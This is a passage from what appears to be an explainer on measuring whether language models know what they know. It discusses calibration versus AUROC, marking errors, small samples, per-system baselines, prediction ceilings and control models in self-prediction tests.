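A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) gives an example of why calibration isn't enough. One model assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right 90% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Another assigns 95% confidence to its right answers and 60% to its wrong ones. If it is right 80% of the time, its average confidence is 88%, so it is overconfident, but its confidence still identifies every error.

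#### Marking errors and small samples

A measure that doesn't depend on the base rate still depends on accurate marking. Cacioli compared four models, measuring each one's confidence by the probability it gave to the words of its own answers. The automatic marker often missed correct answers inside longer sentences. It rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After Cacioli improved the marking, the AUROC of Mistral 7B fell from 0.855 to 0.792, which moved it from first place to third.

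AUROC also requires enough right and wrong answers. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered all 108 marked questions correctly, so the paper couldn't measure how well the model recognises its errors. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared four error detectors on two small models that got only 12 and 5 of 200 questions right. The detector that came last on one model came first on the other, but with so few right answers, chance could explain the change.

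Even with plenty of data, AUROC measures more than self-knowledge. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) notes that it also reflects how well a model does the task. An alternative, meta-d′, adjusts for task performance, but Cacioli argues that it is not well defined for open-ended questions, which don't offer two fixed choices.

### Designing the test

An evaluator can use the same prompts for every system and split them into training and test sets before collecting any replies, for the same reason that builders should split before generating data. Each system's replies then become its own answer key. If the evaluator trains the systems to predict their own behaviour, the answer key for the test set must come from how they behave after that training.

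Each system also needs its own baseline, which is the accuracy it would get by always predicting its most common answer. Suppose system A predicts its own replies with 85% accuracy and system B with 70%. If A gives its most common answer 80% of the time, it gains only 5 of the 20 points available above its baseline. If B gives its most common answer 40% of the time, it gains 30 of 60, so B shows more skill despite its lower score.

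The highest possible score may also be below 100%. If a system replies "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, the best prediction of the reply's second letter is "a", which is right only 70% of the time. An evaluator can estimate this ceiling by running each prompt several times. Blandfort and Pawar estimated it for each model and left out cases where the model's behaviour was too random or too constant to test.

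The control model should train on the same records as the system and take the same test. Where possible, the controls should include a close relative of the system, because an advantage over distantly related models may come from similarity. Swapping the roles of the two models checks whether one is better at prediction in general. A classifier given only the prompts and a question about AI systems in general are both easy controls to add.

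For error detection, the evaluator should report AUROC with its margin of error, along with each system's error rate. The detector in the example works equally well on both systems, but it misses 80 errors per 1,000 answers from the first and 10 from the second. Someone choosing between the systems needs to know about this difference, and their error rates must be measured on a common test to be comparable.
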